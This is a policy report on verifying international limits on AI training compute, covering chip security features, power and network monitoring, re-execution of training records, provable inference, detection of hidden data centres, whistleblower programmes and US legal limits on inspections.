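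Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one that someone else operates. Developers often check systems they control, for instance to confirm that they built them correctly. Checking someone else's system involves all the same technical problems, and the operator may also be lying.

Testing the company's public products would not be enough. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss models the company uses only internally. A dishonest company might also recognise the inspectors' questions and handle them differently. A model's answers also don't show how much compute or what data was used to train it.

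### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the think tank RAND, divide the task into checking four claims. If all four are true, the company or country cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

| Claim | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| The declared work happened as declared | A company reports a training run but gives false data or a false model size |
| The declared work follows the rules | A company openly reports a model that lacks a required safety test |
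| Known clusters did no undeclared work | A forbidden training run shares a cluster with customer service |
| There are no undeclared clusters | A second data centre is missing from the declaration |

A monitoring regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will look for the claim that is easiest to fake. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false training record but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, they would have about a 20 per cent chance of catching a careful cheat. Several small breaches could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall limit.

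The proposed framework has six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so one could still work if another failed. The framework covers only activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Some of the methods could miss smaller projects, which might fall within their margin of error.

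Several of the technical methods need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, so they know the results are genuine. The company controls the room and everything that leaves it, so it can bring in its weights and data, let the agreed tests run offline, and release only a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

Both sides could agree on the test software in advance, but its designers would have to foresee every form of cheating. Human auditors could follow up on suspicious results, though they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, which could investigate as flexibly as a person and then have their memory wiped.

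### Security features inside the chip

The most direct method is to have AI chips report on their own work, using two features that some of them already have. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. If the approved software logs the chip's work, the owner can't simply replace it with software that doesn't. Confidential Computing lets several parties feed encrypted data into an agreed program and see only the result. A developer could supply a model and an inspector could supply test questions, without either seeing the other's data.

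With both features, a chip could issue a certificate for each job, signed with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. The certificate could confirm, for example, that certain code and data produced a certain model. Chips could also refuse to run a job that broke the rules. That would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but it would give whoever approved the jobs some power over other countries' data centres.

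The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting that May, reports that current versions of the technology are typically impractical for large-scale training or for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

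Security is a bigger obstacle. The company being inspected has the chip in its own building and has plenty of time to attack it. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the other side's chips. The United States might doubt a certificate from a Huawei chip, for example.

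### Taps on the network

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. Their designers can put security ahead of speed, and inspectors can add some of them to chips that are already in use. One such device, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. During training, the chips constantly exchange partial results, and the declared code and data should produce a predictable pattern of exchanges. Inspectors could compare the sample with that pattern inside a trusted cluster. Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job would suggest that the monitored chips were also doing something else.

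The fastest links, which carry much of this data, are the hardest to tap. Manufacturers keep the links' designs secret and sometimes build the networking hardware into the same package as the AI chip, so tapping every link would require new hardware. Taps between racks of servers would be easier to install but would miss data exchanged between chips in the same rack. A tap also reveals little about encrypted traffic unless the company shares the key.

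A device that reads the traffic inside a rival's data centre could be very effective for spying. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined, physical scans to confirm that nobody has added anything to the devices, and strict limits on what each device can transmit.

### Power sensors and re-execution

Analog sensors measure the physical side effects of computing, such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals. They record much less detail than a network tap, so they are less likely to leak a company's secrets. They also don't depend on accurate data from the chip itself.

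Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much work a cluster did, and compare this with the declared jobs. They would look for jobs that seemed to take too long, and for power use that was too high or whose pattern didn't match the declared type of work. Suppose a company with 10,000 H100s declares jobs that should take 60 days, but the meters show that the cluster was busy for 90. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster could have done about 10^25 FLOP in the other 30 days, enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

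The company might reply, perhaps correctly, that its code was inefficient. Inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast each job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. They consider this method best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of unexplained compute would matter less.

Sensors show roughly how much work a cluster did but not whether the declared jobs were real. To check the jobs, inspectors could use re-execution, running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. They would need both methods, because re-execution can confirm that a training run took place as described but can't show that the cluster did nothing else.

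### Snapshots and training records

Shavit's scheme combines chip logs, inspections and re-execution. Every AI chip would have firmware (built-in control software) that occasionally paused the chip and copied the portion of the model's weights in its memory. The pauses would be random, because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one.

The owner would keep the copy of the weights, and the chip would record only the copy's hash, a short code computed from all the numbers in it. Changing even one number would change the hash, and nobody could feasibly find another set of weights with the same hash. The hash would therefore commit the owner to the original weights without revealing them to inspectors.

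During training, the developer would also keep a record of the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, and would give inspectors hashes of this record. Inspectors would later choose chips at random and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read the hashes it had stored and look for signs of tampering. The developer would then have to produce a training record that explained each snapshot.

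Inspectors need to know that the record is genuine, but repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original. They would therefore re-execute only a few randomly chosen segments in a trusted cluster. Starting from one recorded checkpoint, they would train on the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A segment passes if

distance between recorded weights and re-run weights < ε,

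where ε (epsilon) is a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because tiny differences in how chips round and add numbers accumulate, so two honest runs never match exactly.

If a record has 1,000 equal segments, re-running 10 of them uses about 1 per cent of the original compute. If a fifth of the segments were false, inspectors choosing 10 at random would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment (1 − 0.8^10). If only one were false, their chance would be 1 per cent. Re-running segments is therefore much more likely to expose an invented training run than a small change to a real one.

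Once inspectors had accepted the record, they could use the trusted cluster to check almost any rule about training. They could calculate the total compute, search the data for forbidden material, or test the finished model, without the developer handing over the data or the model.

Forged records are the main technical problem. Researchers have found ways to create false records that pass earlier versions of the re-execution test. A government might even be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the forbidden run. Shavit wanted a method that would take inspectors little compute to use and provably take a lot of compute to fool, but he did not have one. He suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, so that the developer would have to submit its hashes before knowing which tests the inspectors would use.

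He also proposed that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, which would make a record much harder to invent afterwards. This suits pretraining, where the developer usually knows the data in advance, but it is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning accounts for more of what models can do.

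The firmware would also need to distinguish training from other work that scientists do on AI chips, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do this. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could verify only how the rest were used.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because a large training run leaves evidence on many of them. If 1 per cent of a company's chips hold evidence of a breach, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that n checks all miss is 0.99^n, which falls to 5 per cent when

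n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.

If 1 per cent of a company's chips are incriminating, about 300 random checks would find at least one of them with 95 per cent probability. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are incriminating and hardly at all on how many chips the company owns. But 1,000 incriminating chips would be 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000 and only 0.1 per cent of a stock of a million, so the larger stock would need about 3,000 checks for the same probability of finding one.

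A chip that took part in a forbidden run might not have logged a snapshot in time. Shavit assumed that each chip logs one every 10 days on average, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Allowing for this raises the number of checks in the example from about 300 to about 315.

Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. The figures are for H100s.

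| Size of training run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are much easier to catch because they occupy more chips or last longer. The calculation counts only snapshots taken after a run passes the limit, since earlier ones would look the same as snapshots from a legal run. Monitoring can therefore be expected to catch runs that reach about twice the permitted compute, but not those that barely exceed the limit.

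Shavit imagined a worldwide system covering 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had. Epoch AI's more recent count of about 20 million frontier chips would double the number of inspectors if the chips were equally fast. That is still a modest workforce, but the calculation assumes that every chip has trustworthy firmware and that the inspectors know where all the chips are, neither of which is true today.

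### Listening to the power supply

A power monitor might reveal a breach within seconds, while inspecting logs could take weeks to reveal one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current through it. He recorded a GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours while the GPU was idle, running finished models or training.

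Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference. The model flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors using this approach would not need examples of every form of cheating. He then tested the model on open training and on training disguised in five ways. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, disguised or not.

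He also tested continuous monitoring while training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If each of 100,000 chips at a large site had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or 273,000 a day. They could investigate at most a tiny fraction of them.

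The true rate could be much higher or lower, because this estimate is based on a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with a true rate between about one every 350 hours and one every 1.6 hours (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For 100,000 chips, that is about 7,000 to 1.5 million false alarms a day. Measuring the rate properly would take hundreds or thousands of hours of permitted work.

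Comparing alarms across chips could solve much of this problem. At the measured rate, a group of 1,000 chips would raise about two false alarms a minute, but a hidden training run on all 1,000 chips should set off nearly all the monitors within seconds. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms together. This would work less well if false alarms also came in groups, for instance when a company installed new software on every chip at once.

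The monitor also relies on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It might then miss hidden training without raising false alarms to warn the inspectors. The inspectors would need to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the permitted work changed.

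Kimpson's results are impressive for such a simple sensor, but the experiment treated all training as forbidden. Any agreement that allowed some training would require a monitor to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, which the experiment did not test.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography can provide much stronger evidence than a power reading, though it takes more computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic built it with researchers from several institutions, including EPFL and MIT. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that can show someone did a computation correctly while keeping the secret inputs hidden.

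The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the company's computers produce a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or running the model. Anthropic suggests that customers could use such proofs to check that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, and that the proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

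The prototype worked on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the main measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| GPU time compared with normal inference | About 72 times; about 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
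| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, once per model, for about 16 million requests |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors |

As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such methods as thousands of times slower than normal inference, citing work from 2024. Proving every answer is still too expensive for a large service, at 72 times the normal cost. But inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample, chosen after the company had committed to all its answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7 per cent to the cost of inference.

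The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, meaning it doesn't accept false claims. According to Pogorelec, the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system, so an expert would have to compare the three by hand.

FlashProve can't show what a company's other chips were doing or how the company trained the model. Proofs of training are much further from being practical. Even if their computing overhead were no higher than for proofs of inference, proving a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 72 times as much computing as the run itself. The run would occupy 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and the proof would need another 2.1 million for just as long. Some researchers are trying to prove narrower facts, such as how much compute a run used.

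Inspectors could also recompute some of a model's answers and compare them with the originals, which takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. This is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. In June 2026 MIRI described a demonstration that inference can be reproduced exactly. *TOPLOC* instead allows for small differences and compares compact summaries of the model's internal calculations. In its tests, this method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and worked across different types of GPU. But whoever recomputes the answers needs the model's weights, so checking a secret model would require a trusted cluster.

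### Which tools are ready?

| Tool | Stage in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | Available in some AI chips | Protection against a government that has the chip in its hands |
| Recomputing a model's answers | Prototypes | A secure place to check secret models |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Open-source prototype | A much lower cost |
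| Detecting training from power use | Experiment | Trials on large, busy clusters |
| Re-executing parts of a training run | Research methods | Reliable protection against forged records |
| Network taps between AI chips | Design | New networking hardware and methods of analysis |
| Firmware that logs weight snapshots | Design | A way to recognise training, and adoption by chip makers |
| Trusted clusters for inspections | Design | Agreement on who would build and guard them |

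None of these tools is ready to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Three of the four most developed tools deal with inference, or with whether a chip is training at all. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training itself as a direction for future research.

The delay is partly because most of the problems Baker and colleagues identified in 2025 were receiving little or no attention at the time. Ordinary computer security assumes that a customer can trust someone, such as the chip maker or the cloud company, but in an international agreement, the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the developer might all be helping their government to cheat. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then having the best available hackers attack the systems, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers.

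### Inference only, or training as well?

Since the tools for checking inference are more advanced, an agreement could start with a rule that monitored chips may run finished models but may not train new ones. Amodo's example of a verifiable claim is based on this rule. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a training run was permitted, because any training on those chips would break the rule.

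*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes measures that would each probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. A finished model could reload its approved weights after each wipe, but a training run would lose its latest changes unless it could save them elsewhere in time. Another is to recompute outputs precisely enough to cut the capacity of any covert channel in them to below 0.01 per cent. Without this check, a developer might hide material in the outputs for training a model at another site.

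Inspectors would need to confirm that each wipe had happened. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to do this that might not require new hardware. Inspectors send a chip enough random data to fill its memory, then ask for parts of it back. If the chip returns the correct data quickly, it must be holding the random data, which leaves no space for anything else.

The main argument for starting with inference is that it would give governments time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that developing algorithms to get around such measures would take at least a year, though it calls this a guess. The measures might take about a year to put in place, so governments would have about two years in total to develop something better. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for new algorithms, which is doubtful given the speed-up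 that METR found at Anthropic.

An inference-only rule also has commercial appeal. Companies already want to know that nobody has tampered with the models they run, and customers want to know which model they are paying for, so developers may build much of the verification technology without a treaty.

But the rule would stop all training on the chips it covered, including training everyone considered harmless. Governments that want to cap the size of training runs, require certain safeguards or limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research would still have to verify training. They might also want to know how a company had trained the model it was running, and monitoring inference would not show them that.

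Inference can also contribute to the activity a treaty is trying to limit, by producing attempts for reinforcement learning or helping to design a successor model. To catch this, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, which is probably more sensitive than whether the chips were training.

An inference-only rule therefore best suits an emergency halt, when governments need a rule they can check quickly and are willing to stop useful training as well. An agreement that allowed training within limits would need the less mature tools. It could require less checking if it confined training to a few closely inspected sites and allowed only inference on all other chips. But those sites could be very large, since capabilities research takes most of the company's compute in Dean and Larsen's example.

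## Could a hidden project go unnoticed?

A company could pass every technical check at its declared data centres while training a forbidden model at an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore separate three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect finding undeclared chips to become impossible first as compute limits fall, because smaller sites leave fewer signs.

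If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the number of hidden chips could not grow, so inspectors would need to search for them only once, when the agreement began.

Early nuclear safeguards missed Iraq's secret programme, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the stronger system under the Additional Protocol. But a programme that nobody has found would not appear in that record.

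### How many chips are missing?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses public information to link all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. It starts mainly from chip makers' reported revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Tracing is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

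Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the sites that researchers have located hold only about 3 million chips. Some ownership records may also be wrong, because a smuggled chip can still be counted as belonging to the company that first bought it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The missing chips probably have many owners, so a single project is unlikely to hold them all. If one did, and all the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

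The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips under the joint American and Chinese regime it proposes. Of 20.2 million chips, the other 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000. If they were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

The project's forecasters nevertheless calculate that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A single large training run is only part of that work, and the hidden project would have far less compute for research than today's leading companies. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

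### What satellites and electricity records reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10 MW site, with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but would need large chillers or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building would therefore look odd.

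Smaller sites look more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only common air-conditioning equipment.

A test of automatic detection fits this pattern. Joshua Clymer built a classifier in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They don't give the total number of sites in the sample, so it is hard to judge how reliably the classifier finds large ones. Finding 20 out of 20, for example, would still be consistent with a classifier that misses one in seven.

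They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. If it examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding previously unknown data centres, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

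Overhead images are much better for checking a known site than for finding a hidden one. The American AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

Heat sensors may help detect a hidden project. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from AI chips is hard to mask. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take infrared images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists infrared imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

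Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified in the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site in the first group, but they would need a way to narrow down the second. They would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could block.

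Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. With deliberate concealment, they think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, that they studied concealment only briefly, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

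### Which compute limits could outsiders police?

The table applies the 10 MW figure to 100-day training runs at 40 per cent of full speed. It assumes 1 kW per H100, including cooling and other equipment.

| Compute (FLOP) | Where the threshold appears | H100s needed | Power | Above 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes |
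| 10^26 | California's SB 53; FRONTIER Act | 29,000 | 29 MW | Yes |
| 10^25 | Ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues; licences proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre; EU AI Act | 2,900 | 3 MW | No |
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10^22 | Monitoring proposed by Scher and colleagues | 3 | 3 kW | No |

Outsiders would therefore have a good chance of finding a site large enough to break the 10^27 ban in 100 days. They would probably miss a site breaking either of the two lower bans, or one running a 10^25 job without the licence that two of the proposals require.

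Limits on a cluster's speed produce a similar split. The largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow, about 10,000 H100s, is at the edge of what satellites can detect, and their licensing threshold is well below that, at 100 H100s. Aguirre's figures are ten times higher, so satellites could probably detect a cluster large enough for him to ban, but not one just above his licensing threshold of 1,000.

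The power estimates are approximate. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which would raise the figure for a 10^26 run to 38 MW. A longer run would need fewer chips and less power.

Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, which would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. At that efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations lasting 100 days would need about 13 MW, not far above the level at which the classifier began to miss sites.

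Looking for buildings therefore won't let outsiders check the lowest limits, which leave the most room for better algorithms. Outsiders have to track chips and rely on people who know about the project.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer can also divide a training run among many small groups of chips. Each group trains on different data, and the groups combine their results over the internet. Ordinary internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre, so developers have usually considered this impractical for large models.

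In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unregistered clusters also covers chips in different places if they work together or have fast enough links. Training across several unregistered sites would therefore be illegal, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that this would be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

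To find out how serious the problem was, a MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well such training would work at larger scales. The results led MIRI to add a memory limit, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit affects chips with a lot of memory for their speed, because an owner could put fewer of them at each unregistered site.

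MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites. The developer would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. These estimates extrapolate from small experiments to a scale that nobody has tried.

Spreading the chips across several sites makes satellites and electricity records almost useless for finding them. Sixteen H100s draw around 20 kW, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. But the project still has to obtain the chips, so tracking them remains effective. The project also needs more people, and inspectors who find one site may discover links to others. MIRI concludes that an operation on this scale would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

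That conclusion is much less secure for smaller runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 290 H100s for 100 days, or 18 sites of 16 chips each if dividing the work caused no loss of speed. In practice, dividing the work would slow it down, so the run would need more sites, but a small group could still manage them.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Many kinds of people could know about a hidden project. Baker and colleagues list researchers, officials, builders, guards, suppliers and finance staff, among others. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

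A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report what they know. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a nearby office secured by the inspectors. All visits would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inspectors would ask employees to check the declarations that concern their own work. Someone who knew nothing about a secret project might still notice that a declared number was wrong. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what the inspectors could ask.

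Money can also encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm a report independently, which would discourage false accusations. They also suggest offering asylum, since a person who exposes a government's secret project may not be able to stay in the country.

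The EU already protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, but employers often retaliate anyway. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) addresses a less obvious risk, that an inspection can itself expose a whistleblower. If inspectors visited only places that someone had reported, an employer could infer from any visit that there was an informer. The paper looks for ways to choose audits that use the information in each report while protecting its source. For example, inspectors could mix visits based on reports with random ones.

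Interviews may produce evidence even when the people interviewed don't mean to provide any, because people who have agreed on a false story can contradict one another. But inspectors can interview only people they know about, and the staff of an undeclared site would not be on the employer's list.

Inspectors could look for hidden projects by keeping track of specialists. If several well-known chip engineers stopped publishing and left their usual employers, inspectors would have a reason to ask where they had gone. This works best in small fields. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A government might need such people to defeat the security features of monitored chips. But tracking them would intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong.

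Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But most countries have much weaker agencies than the United States or China, so they would have to trust what the stronger ones told them. Evidence from a secret source is also hard for anyone else to check.

### How many people can keep a secret?

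Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how secrets get out:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each person reveals it in a year, deliberately or by accident. φ is the chance that at least one of them reveals it in a year, and L is the chance that the secret has come out within t years.

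He estimated p from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to about 245 in a million per person per year. For a hidden AI project that lasts two years, they give the following results.

| People who know | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
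|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 287 (GPT-4's named contributors) | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1,254 (Gemini's named contributors) | 1% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 84% |

Involving more people makes exposure more likely, but the model's estimates vary too widely to show how many people would be too many. A project would have an even chance of being exposed within two years if it involved about 1,700 people at the highest rate, or 104,000 at the lowest.

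Grimes deliberately chose figures that make conspirators look better at keeping secrets. For the surveillance programme, for example, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer probably knew about it. But he could study only secrets that came out, and all three came out in a country with a free press. Tens of thousands of people kept the Soviet biological weapons programme largely secret for more than a decade. Many workers on a secret project also know too little to report anything useful.

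In the model, each person decides whether to speak independently of everyone else. This is unlikely in a secret project, whose leaders would choose loyal staff and subject them all to the same threats. If the 1,254 people in the table always acted in groups of ten, they would count as about 125 independent people, and the chance of exposure at the highest rate would fall from 41 per cent to 6 per cent.

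*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a study of silence in Britain's National Health Service, models conspirators who take their colleagues' behaviour into account. They recruit only as many people as they need, since each extra member makes discovery more likely. The paper also finds that offering participants amnesty can make them the most likely source of exposure. An AI agreement could offer similar amnesty to people who had worked on a forbidden project.

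Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably sign a strict treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. Such worry is plausible in the population as a whole, but a government that planned to cheat would avoid hiring people who shared it.

A hidden project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still have to lead the project and build and maintain the data centres. They also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

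## What legal limits do inspection and reporting meet?

Even if a whistleblower led them to a hidden project, inspectors would need legal authority to enter the building. In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, the Constitution limits searches, protects trade secrets as property and restricts what the government can make a company say. Congress could still require monitoring, but these limits constrain how it could write the law.

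### Searching a private data centre

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. The police normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. An inspector on a routine visit has no such cause. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), which involved a San Francisco tenant who had turned away a housing inspector, the Supreme Court approved an administrative warrant for such visits. To get one, inspectors must show that the visit is part of a reasonable inspection programme, but they don't need to suspect a violation in that particular building.

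The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) applied similar reasoning to business records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. By five votes to four, the court struck down the requirement to show the register on demand because owners could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. The court left in place the duty to keep the register. An officer can still demand the register with a subpoena, a simple form that needs no evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the owner can challenge it first.

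A law could therefore require AI companies to log what their chips do and let inspectors subpoena the logs. Inspectors could still make surprise visits, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. The court suggested that officers could guard a register if they feared someone would alter it. Computer logs would be harder to guard, because an operator could delete them remotely.

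Inspectors may not need a warrant at all in "closely regulated" industries. The Supreme Court had recognised only four by 2015: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even in these industries, a warrantless inspection must meet three conditions from *New York v. Burger* (1987). The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must make them regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant.

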